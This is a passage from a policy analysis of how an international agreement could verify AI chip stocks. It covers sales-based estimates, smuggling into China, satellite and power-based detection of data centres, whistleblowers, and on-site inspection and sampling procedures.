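Nvidia does not regularly publish how many chips it sells, so the institute's researchers work backwards from its revenue:

number of chips ≈ revenue from that type of chip ÷ average price

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing revenue by price. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of revenue from computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The *Methodology* divides such totals among chip types using executives' remarks to investors, and estimates prices from press and analysts' reports. It attributes about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025 to the H100 and H200, which belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. At about $30,000 each, that means 4.2 million chips, and the full model gives 4.3 million.

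Totals from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's estimates. He said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's Hopper estimate was slightly high, and its estimate of 2.54 million Blackwells was about 15 per cent low. These errors nearly cancel in the number of chips but not in computing power, because each Blackwell is much more powerful. The missing Blackwells come to about 1.15 million H100-equivalents and the extra Hoppers to 300,000. The net shortfall of some 850,000 is more than the institute's central estimate of all the chips ever smuggled into China.

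The Hopper comparison is also a weaker test than it appears. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data records that in January the researchers fixed a programming error and found that their Hopper count now exceeded Nvidia's disclosure. They then raised their assumed prices, which lowered the count. This was a sensible use of new information, but the close match is now partly a result of that adjustment.

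Google's chips, called TPUs, require more steps because Google mostly uses or rents them out instead of selling them. The researchers start with the revenue of Broadcom, the company that supplies them, and estimate Google's share. They then work out a price from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

They consider margins between 50 and 65 per cent plausible. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would then sell for between $2,000 and about $2,860, so the same revenue could represent about 40 per cent more chips at a 50 per cent margin than at a 65 per cent margin. They estimate that Google's TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

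Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are wider, with a top end about twice the bottom. They are 90 per cent intervals, meaning that the researchers think there is a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies inside. The interval allows only for the uncertainties they put into the model, however, and three revisions in early 2026 show how far new evidence or a simple mistake can move the result:

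| Figure revised | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Trainium2 chips | From about 2.5 million to 1.4 million | Amazon published a count |
| Computing power of Google's TPUs | Up 36 per cent | Experts said that Google had switched to newer models sooner |
| World total in the ownership data | Down by about 1 million H100-equivalents | The data had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice |

The first Trainium2 estimate relied heavily on two large data centres and on guesses about their share of all Trainium2 chips. An estimate based on manufacturing would have been closer. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used chip-packaging capacity to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding about 300,000 from 2024 gives a total of about 1.4 million.

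One good forecast is weak evidence, but there is reason to expect factory records to be more accurate than outside estimates, because so few companies make the parts that inspectors could check their records against each other. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory they use. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how to convert a number of chips into the wafers, memory and packaging needed to make them. Inspectors could work backwards from the components to the number of chips. If TSMC had recorded enough wafers for 5 million chips but the memory makers had delivered enough memory for 6 million, inspectors would know to ask about the difference.

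Some of the chips that have been sold are not yet in use. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the finished machine may reach a data centre months later. Assuming a delay of three months, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating by then. On that estimate, inspectors who visited every data centre on 31 December would have found 4 million fewer H100-equivalents than had been sold, even if nobody had hidden any chips. The sales figures also leave out stock that Nvidia has yet to sell. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but it expects retirements to make little difference while the stock is growing so fast.

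### Dividing the chips among owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data combines Nvidia's statements with analysts' estimates to gauge who bought its chips. Nvidia said that its five largest cloud customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Epoch AI uses the analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the five, then checks the result against each customer's total investment. It also allows for discounts, because a buyer that pays 5 to 10 per cent less per chip gets about 3 to 6 per cent more chips than its share of revenue would imply.

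Estimates are much more precise where a company has published its own figures. The American cloud company CoreWeave reported that it had 250,000 processors and 360 megawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2024. The researchers used these and later power figures to estimate that it owned between 507,000 and 534,000 processors at the end of 2025, a range of about 5 per cent.

In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These shares are based on ownership, so computing power that the AI developer OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's.

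The double count arose in this second stage, when the researchers assigned chips to Oracle but did not subtract all of them from the category for other owners. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data reports the correction on 15 April. The mistake had inflated the world total by about 5 per cent, but all of the excess was in the "other" category, where the proportional error was much larger. If Koopmanschap and Barten's 3.36 million is the corrected figure, the earlier one was about 30 per cent too high. If they used the uncorrected data, the true figure is nearer 2.4 million. The corrected ownership total agrees with the separate sales total, and a treaty body could require the same agreement as a routine check.

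### China's recorded stock

China's stock of chips is the hardest large stock to estimate because it comes from three sources, and outsiders have good records for only one, Nvidia's legal sales. The company's accounts support an estimate of about 400,000 H100-equivalents sold legally to Chinese customers since 2022.

For chips made in China, the researchers rely on analysts' estimates, which disagree. The main producer is Huawei, which makes the Ascend series. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips and the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, since Huawei has also used parts made abroad. If so, the disagreement may be less about how many chips the factories produce than about which chips to count,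 much like the dispute between NATO and the Warsaw Pact over which troops to count.

Recorded imports and domestic chips together gave Chinese companies just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This share, the 1.12 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's balance, excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Data on Chinese computing clusters are no more certain. The US Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff use them in a chart of AI investment, treats them as lower limits because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

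China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported that the country had 788 exaFLOP (788 × 10¹⁸ operations) a second of "intelligent computing" capacity in mid-2025. If the ministry measured this at 16-bit precision, at which an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second, the total is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. At 8-bit precision it would be half that. The higher number is compatible with the institute's figure of 1.12 million for six months later. But the ministry's figure is a single national total with no list of sites or chip types, so inspectors cannot use it to choose sites to visit or to determine whether officials included smuggled chips.

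### Estimating what smugglers brought in

The third source is smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. It combined two estimates, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China.

For the first, they compiled allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of this. Megaspeed is one. In the other, US prosecutors accuse several people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company, although the indictment says explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China. The researchers reduce the allegations to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then increase them to allow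 for smuggling that nobody noticed:

total smuggled ≈ alleged chips that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The assumed detection rate has the largest effect on the result. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived and investigators detect 80 per cent of smuggling, the total is under 190,000. It rises to 600,000 if they detect 25 per cent, and to 1.5 million if they detect 10 per cent. The central assumption is 25 per cent, partly because roughly that share of tax evasion and about a third of corporate fraud come to light. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either, and the evidence so far cannot show which. This method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

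The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. The researchers assume there were 38 to 150 sellers that year, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. At the midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, 75 sellers with about 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000 chips. The researchers then raise the total because some buyers arrange their own imports. For both years combined, this method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

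The combined range is narrower than either model's own range because the researchers averaged random draws from the two models, so a high draw from one often offset a low draw from the other. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the two models' errors have different causes. The models share some evidence, since several brokers appear in both sets of cases, and the researchers acknowledge that they often cannot tell whether a chip on sale in China is one that an indictment mentions.

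Most of the smuggled chips are probably already counted in the world total. Nvidia sold them, usually to a server assembler or a small Asian cloud company, so they would fall under "other" owners. If so, about a fifth of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents in that category were really in China. Reassigning them would raise China's stock from 1.12 million to about 1.8 million without changing the world total. Across the range of smuggling estimates, China's total could be anywhere from 1.4 million to 2.7 million, even if the recorded 1.12 million were exactly right.

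### Whether the estimates check one another

Two other groups have published smuggling estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in its working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended this estimate to 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Each of the three medians lies well within the ranges of the other two estimates.

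This agreement adds little evidence, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI based its count of sellers on the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction. The main new evidence is the collection of diversion cases, and two unproven cases dominate it.

Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled, 23 per cent more than ChinaTalk's estimate of 378,000. The difference in computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, is 47 per cent because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells. Inspectors would therefore need to know the mix of chip types as well as the number of chips.

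ChinaTalk has estimated China's whole stock in two ways, getting about 2.7 million from the supply of chips and about 2.8 million from the demand for them. Both figures are well above the 1.8 million implied by the Epoch AI medians. Different cut-off dates could explain some of that gap, because the stock is growing quickly. A supply-side total must also include an estimate of smuggling, and the amount that goes undetected is uncertain. A demand-side estimate is more independent in principle, but converting the use of AI services into chips requires assumptions about how busy and efficient the chips are, and an analyst who already knows the supply figure may be influenced by it.

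Trade records come closest to an independent check. A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear in the statistics of both countries. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. It makes sense that China's figure is higher, because smugglers have to mislead officials in the exporting country, while Chinese importers have less reason to lie since selling the chips inside China is legal.

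Part of the $3.2 billion gap could have innocent explanations. Customs offices usually record imports by the country where the goods were made, so a server assembled in Malaysia and shipped through Hong Kong could appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia but in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also have contained no AI chips. If the whole $3.2 billion was smuggled hardware at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of the median estimate. Some of these chips may also appear in the diversion cases, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

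Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises an October 2026 estimate by the institute, based on customs data, that 72 per cent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China. The ownership data for the end of 2025 put China's share at about 5.5 per cent without smuggled chips and 9 per cent with the median smuggling estimate. Customs data track where chips went, while ownership data track who bought them, but the customs figure still makes it less likely that China has several times as many chips as the ownership data suggest.

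A US government with access to Nvidia's customer records, or a treaty body with access to both countries' customs files, could improve on all of these estimates by matching individual shipments instead of annual totals and asking the exporter about any that didn't match. But companies that set out to deceive customs would have falsified some of those records, and the chips have already left the buildings named in them.

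### What 660,000 missing chips could do

The remainder limits how much computing power someone could be hiding, provided that the production figure is right. Suppose that each of 660,000 H100-equivalents performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, about half its peak 8-bit speed. Together they perform 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second, so a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6.6 × 10²⁰) ≈ 760,000 seconds, or about nine days

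That run is 50 times the size at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. But the calculation assumes all the chips work as one cluster, which is unlikely. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The largest single purchases from brokers that reporters have described were of 2,400 and 4,800 chips. A cluster of 2,400 H100s would need more than six years for the same run.

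The Supermicro case is more worrying because it could involve about 141,000 H100-equivalents. If they were all in one place, they could finish the run in 41 days. Prosecutors say the servers went through a network of brokers, so the chips may have gone to many buyers.

Scattered chips matter more if the limit on training compute is lower. The 2,400 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in five days, and MIRI's draft treaty would ban training at that size. With a limit that low, inspectors would have to account for hundreds of separate purchases. If the limit were 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead, they could concentrate on finding places where buyers had gathered tens of thousands of chips.

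A Chinese company may run smuggled chips openly in an ordinary data centre, and the Chinese government could include them in a declaration. The government would first have to be confident that the United States would not use the declaration to prosecute the suppliers or demand the chips back. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date. American officials might object that this would reward smuggling, but without an amnesty, Chinese companies would have a strong reason to leave out the chips that the United States finds hardest to count.

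### How growth changes the importance of an error

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s, a tenth of the computing power of all AI chips bought worldwide by the end of 2025.

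If the total stock grows at the same rate, any fixed error in the count of old chips soon becomes a small share of the total. The table starts from 20 million H100-equivalents and assumes that 660,000 are missing, that inspectors monitor every new chip, and that no old chips wear out.

| Years after the count | World stock if growth continues | Missing share if growth continues | Missing share under a freeze |
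|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 50 million | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 125 million | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 313 million | 0.2% | 3.3% |

Growth may slow well before the third year, but even one year at this rate would cut the missing share by more than half. Negotiators who plan to allow growth could therefore accept a rough first count and put most of their effort into monitoring factories.

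This works only if the smuggling of new chips stops. By the institute's median estimates, smugglers brought in 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. Smuggling tripled while sales grew about two and a half times, so without monitoring, the error would have grown at least as fast as the stock of chips.

The world's growth is also a poor guide to China's. By the median estimate, smuggled chips make up about 37 per cent of China's total, compared with 3.3 per cent of the world's. If China's declared stock grew by only 50 per cent a year, smuggled chips would still be 15 per cent of its total after three years. Growth that slow is plausible without large imports, since the institute expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Under a freeze, the share would stay at 37 per cent, and a ratio between the two countries' stocks would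 include this error for as long as the agreement lasted.

Missing chips can do as much as before even when their share of the total falls, which is why the MIRI draft focuses on their absolute number. If training methods also keep improving at the rate the draft assumes, a hidden cluster would become more useful even as its share shrank. But a rival with a monitored stock many times larger would probably be far ahead of anything the hidden cluster could train. That lead matters if the agreement is meant to preserve a balance between states, but not if it is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

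The institute's sales model assumes that chips typically last three to six years, so a state with no secret supplier would gradually lose its undeclared stock to wear, even under a freeze. Until then, a freeze based on the 2025 estimates would leave the United States unsure whether China held 1.4 million H100-equivalents or almost twice as many.

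## Finding and counting chips from the air and on site

Sales records can show that chips are missing from a declaration, but not which building they are in. To find out, a government has to search for likely buildings and then get someone inside. Large sites are easier to find because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and removing that heat takes a lot of equipment.

### What satellites can see

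Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. These features vary between countries. In China, for example, substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, though cables still come out of them.

Once analysts have found a site, they can use its cooling equipment to estimate how many chips it could hold:

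power for computing = number of cooling units × capacity of each ÷ allowance for other sources of heat

number of chips = power for computing ÷ power per chip, including its share of the servers and network

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at one building in Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document. The model was also close at the only other site for which Epoch AI had a true figure. At the remaining sites, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of less certain figures, a range that partly reflects adjustments the researchers made to fit those same figures. They expect about 80 per cent of site estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

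Suppose the cooling equipment at one of country B's sites implies 20 MW for computing. If each chip draws 700 watts and the rest of the equipment adds 74 per cent to that, the site could hold about 16,400 chips. If this estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 either way, the range is 11,700 to 23,000. Country A could use this to challenge a declaration of 5,000 chips, but not one of 14,000.

Estimates of computing power also depend on the type of chip, because newer chips do more computing for each watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Each megawatt would then support about 2,290 H100-equivalents, up from 840. An analyst who measured the electrical power correctly but guessed the wrong chip generation could misestimate the computing power by a factor of nearly three.

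Some buildings don't fit the model. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space, but someone hiding a data centre could accept a less efficient layout.

Satellite images are most useful for checking claims about a known site. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, presents two case studies. The first is a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame still looked incomplete in August, although Khazna may have used the term differently. The second is xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis,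 Tennessee, where aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines, while the permits allowed 15.

According to a Federation of American Scientists study, satellite imagery is poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and most public surveys don't attempt this. Epoch AI usually starts with news, company announcements, social media posts or existing databases. For example, it learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building in Mississippi, then searched images of the right county for buildings like Amazon's others. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) likewise used aerial images to confirm addresses its researchers already had, and warns that new sites may not appear in the available images.

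Even so, these methods can locate a large share of the world's chips. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database of sites covered 45 per cent of the AI computing power in operation, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 78 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten had put the figure at 15 per cent in July. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits, so the same effort would probably find a smaller share of the chips in a secretive country.

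### Heat and electricity

A thermal camera can help show whether a data centre is running. Scher and colleagues write that sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents generally have distinctive heat signatures, but they give no measurements. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents releases about 10 MW of heat, roughly as much as a hectare of ground receives from strong midday sun. The heat should therefore be easier to see at night, and harder if the owner spreads it over a wide area or releases it into a river.

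Electricity records can also help inspectors find data centres, because a busy data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. However, so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. They also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. Inspectors can therefore use electricity records to list sites to visit, but not to determine which ones contain AI chips.

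Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter in case someone has secretly converted one into a data centre. They also note that power lines to large sites are easy to see from above, and that burying them would involve visible construction. But a site with its own generators may not need power lines, and a government hiding a data centre is unlikely to hand over accurate electricity records for it.

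### How small a site can be and still be found

Scher and colleagues rate each search method for clusters of different sizes, and Koopmanschap and Barten examine where each method stops working. Both assessments are expert judgements. The table compares them with the one measured test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, Joshua Clymer's trial of software for recognising data centres in satellite images.

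| Size in H100-equivalents | Scher and colleagues' rating for foreign inspectors (judgement) | Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion (judgement) | Clymer's test (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (about 100 MW) | Satellites and power monitoring very useful | Detectable, and difficult to hide on purpose | Found every site above 10 MW |
| 10,000 (about 10 MW) | Satellites and power monitoring very useful | Mostly detectable, unless the owner hides it | Found every site above 10 MW |
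| 1,000 (about 1 MW) | Satellites somewhat useful, power monitoring not | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | Missed sites of 1.2 and 3.2 MW |
| 100 (about 0.1 MW) | Neither useful | No distinguishing feature | Missed two sites of 0.5 MW, and tested none this small |

The two groups largely agree, and cooling equipment explains most of the pattern. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large chillers but fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a building that small would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

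Clymer's test is weak support for a treaty. It included only four sites below 10 MW, and the software missed all of them. No owner is known to have been hiding a site from satellites. A high detection rate is also of limited use if the software flags too many ordinary buildings. In a country with a million large buildings, wrongly flagging one in a thousand would give analysts 1,000 false leads to check. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

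The figure will also become out of date, because satellites and electricity records show power use, not computing speed. At the Omaha site's current average power per H100-equivalent, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 12 MW, just above the level at which Clymer's software found every site. At the average projected for 2028, they would need only 4.4 MW. A survey that finds every 10 MW site could then miss clusters with more than twice the computing power of the smallest it can reliably find today.

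Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but the pictures show only the outside of a building, and a state can keep aircraft out of its airspace. Sensors near a suspected site can pick up vibrations from fans and pumps, which may help with an underground data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten see these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, since someone must first know where to put them. Internet traffic is also a poor indicator of a training run, because the run's heavy traffic stays inside the cluster.

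### Suppliers, staff and whistleblowers

Paper records and people can lead inspectors to sites too small to recognise from above. Scher and colleagues rate supplier records as very useful to foreign inspectors for sites of every size down to 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could sample sales by Nvidia, Huawei or a server maker and ask each buyer to show where the chips are now. This could locate some of the unaccounted-for chips, though records of sales to smugglers would probably lead to a front company.

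A data centre also needs builders, electricians, cooling technicians and people to replace failed parts. Inspectors could interview some of them separately and look for contradictions. If a technician remembers servicing four halls at a site whose plan shows three, inspectors can ask the owner about the fourth.

Whistleblowers could reveal a site of any size. Suppose that m people know about it and each has a chance p of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently:

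chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret within a year, a secret shared by 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of coming out in that time, while one shared by 20 people has an 18 per cent chance. Nobody knows the real chance for each person. A government can reduce it by choosing loyal staff, threatening their families, or telling most of the staff that the site is an ordinary data centre.

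In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs of the secret weapons work there. The site's reactor had already been running for more than twenty years. Vanunu then spent 18 years in prison. An agreement could offer whistleblowers rewards and asylum, but they would still have to leave the country or contact inspectors without being caught.

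Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple and see precedents for both, but are unsure how well either would work against a determined state. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors at every size. They reason that states would sign the treaty they propose only if many people were already worried about AI, which would make staff more willing to report a violation. That may not hold for a more modest agreement, such as a freeze that two governments accept mainly to save money.

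### Tracking chips or data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips because they cannot rely on finding every data centre that matters. If developers learn to train models well across distant sites, twenty clusters of 5,000 H100s could replace one cluster of 100,000. A state could afford this even if it cost 30 per cent more. Each cluster would draw about 6 MW, the power used by 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide one.

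They also point out that most data centres have nothing to do with AI. In 2024 they cited an estimate that other kinds of computing used more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity. Inspecting every medium-sized or large data centre would mean visiting hundreds or thousands of sites, some of them running classified government networks, just to check for AI chips. The chips come from fewer than twenty factories, and inspectors could start tracking them there.

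MIRI, where Scher works, has since answered the objection that countries would cheat on its draft treaty. It argues that supplier audits, satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers would together make large covert projects hard to hide. This is reasonable for a single site with 100,000 chips, but less convincing for twenty scattered sites unless the supplier audits work, and those audits are themselves a way of tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, so the disagreement is mostly about which to rely on.

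Tracking chips from the factory is of limited use for a starting count because it covers only chips made after tracking begins. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if states could bring all new chips under control, they would need to search for hidden sites only when an agreement started. The search for buildings therefore matters most for chips that companies have already bought. If B keeps its 100,000 hidden chips in one place, A will probably notice more than 100 MW of cooling equipment, but if B divides them among twenty sites, every site will be below the size at which Clymer's software worked.

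### Inspecting a declared data centre

Counting chips at a declared site is much easier. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, because counting chips and installing cameras require no new technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a period of trial inspections first, noting that the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for thirteen years before governments settled on its model inspection agreement.

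The parties would first have to agree on what counts as one site. Epoch AI generally treats buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre if they are less than about 10 kilometres apart. Inspectors would need a list of chips for each building, or the owner could move chips between buildings ahead of them.

An inspection could then follow much the same sequence as the 1988 inspection at Rechitsa. Suppose B declares a building with 10,000 H100s, in 1,250 servers with eight chips each. Before the visit, B supplies a floor plan showing every rack, with the serial numbers of the servers and chips in it. Once the inspectors name the building, B must stop all deliveries and removals. Some inspectors watch the exits as soon as they arrive, and satellite images may show lorries that left before then.

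The others start with the floor plan. They measure the building from outside and compare its dimensions with those of the rooms inside, since a gap of several metres could be a hidden hall. They also trace the main power cables and cooling pipes. The declared servers should draw around 13 MW at full load, so a supply of 30 MW would need an explanation. The owner might have added spare capacity for future growth, as owners often do.

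Next the inspectors count the racks. With four servers in each, 1,250 servers fill about 313 racks, and the hall will have more racks for data storage and network equipment. The inspectors look inside every rack, because one labelled as storage could hold AI chips. They read the serial number on the outside of each server and compare it with B's list.

The label on a server doesn't prove what is inside. B's technicians can use software to read each chip's serial number within minutes, but B controls the software and could make it return false numbers. Electronic identity checks inside the chips could make faking them harder. Without these checks, the inspectors choose some servers at random, and B's technicians shut them down, slide them out and remove the lids. The inspectors read the number on each chip and compare the chip's appearance with a reference example from the manufacturer. They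 could also ask B to run a short speed test, in case someone has put the markings of a fast chip on a slow one.

Finally, the inspectors install cameras at the doors and put numbered seals on racks that B doesn't expect to open. Both sides sign a report listing what the inspectors counted and anything they could not resolve. B's technicians will have to break some seals to replace failed chips, so the report also needs to set out how they record each replacement and where they keep the failed chip until an inspector has seen it.

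### What the owner would want to keep secret

The model weights are probably the most valuable thing in the building, and a thief could copy them without taking any hardware. The owner would also want to keep secret its training data and code, its customers' names, the design of its network, and any weakness in the building's security. American companies already worry about this. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report, circulated inside the White House, with that finding. Chinese inspectors would add to those worries, and Chinese companies would have similar fears about American inspectors.

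Inspectors can count chips without seeing what is stored on them. Technicians can remove a server's drives before opening it, and the copy of the weights in a chip's own memory disappears when the power goes off. The owner can cover screens, network equipment and the labels on cables, much as hosts covered warheads under New START. Inspectors can leave their phones outside and stay with an escort. Cameras need to show only the doors and the aisles between racks.

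Equipment that inspectors bring is harder to agree on. B may suspect that a camera contains a hidden transmitter, while A may suspect that a camera supplied by B has been altered. Inspectors could bring several identical cameras, let B choose one to take apart, and use the others in the building. A would risk being caught if it tampered with any of them, because it doesn't know which one B will pick.

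Military sites will be the hardest to inspect. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, and a government may refuse to let a rival near its intelligence agencies' computers under any conditions. Negotiators could let such a government move a declared number of chips into a sealed area. Inspectors would count the chips as they went in and watch the exits, but would never see the chips in use.

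Rules on how chips are used would require far more access than a simple count, which could begin before any of the following proposals were ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes auditors who monitor whole laboratories and read the logs that companies already keep of their experiments. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford report by Ben Harack and colleagues, instead proposes installing special-purpose devices in data centres, and finds that this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes another proposal for rivals to check what happens inside a data centre, but many parts of that proposal still need extensive work.

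### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to open every server. The number of checks they need is approximately:

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of entries inspectors check, N is the number of entries on the declared list, d is the number of false entries they want to be able to detect, and β is the chance they will accept of missing all d. An entry is false if its chip is missing or is not the declared type.

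The formula comes from asking how likely all the false entries are to escape. If inspectors check n of N entries, one false entry escapes with a chance of 1 − n/N. For all d to escape, the chance is roughly that number multiplied by itself d times, with a small correction because inspectors don't check the same entry twice:

β ≈ (1 − n ÷ (N − (d − 1)/2))ᵈ

Solving this for n gives the first formula. For a list of 100,000 chips and a 5 per cent chance of missing the fault, the results are:

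| False entries on the list | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 30 |
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 26,000 |

Inspectors can find a large fraud with few checks, but to find ten false entries they would have to examine more than a quarter of the list. Negotiators therefore need to decide how many missing chips would matter. If the agreement bans only training runs that need tens of thousands of chips, 300 checks are plenty. Under MIRI's draft treaty, which requires owners to register any set of more than 16 H100s, inspectors might want to detect as few as 17 missing chips, which would take about 16,000 checks.

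The calculation assumes that a check always exposes a false entry. If a forged serial number fools inspectors half the time, they need about twice as many checks to have the same chance of catching one of 1,000 false entries. The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose each chip separately. If they instead open whole servers, which hold eight chips each, they need to check more chips, because B could leave whole servers empty. The 1,000 missing chips would then be 125 empty servers out of 12,500. Inspectors would need to open about 295 servers, rather than the 38 that hold 300 chips, to have the same chance of finding an empty one. Five teams could do this in about 20 hours if each server took twenty minutes.

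Even a perfect result would show only that the declared list was correct, because inspectors choose every check from that list.

### Challenge inspections

To look for undeclared chips, inspectors need the right to enter undeclared sites. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such visits, called challenge inspections. Suppose A's satellites show large new chillers on a food warehouse in B, and a former electrician says that he installed server racks there. A gives the inspectors the warehouse's coordinates, and B must let them in within an agreed number of hours. Scher and colleagues note that a data centre is unmistakable from the inside, so the inspectors need only a quick look in every room to see whether the warehouse contains a large cluster.

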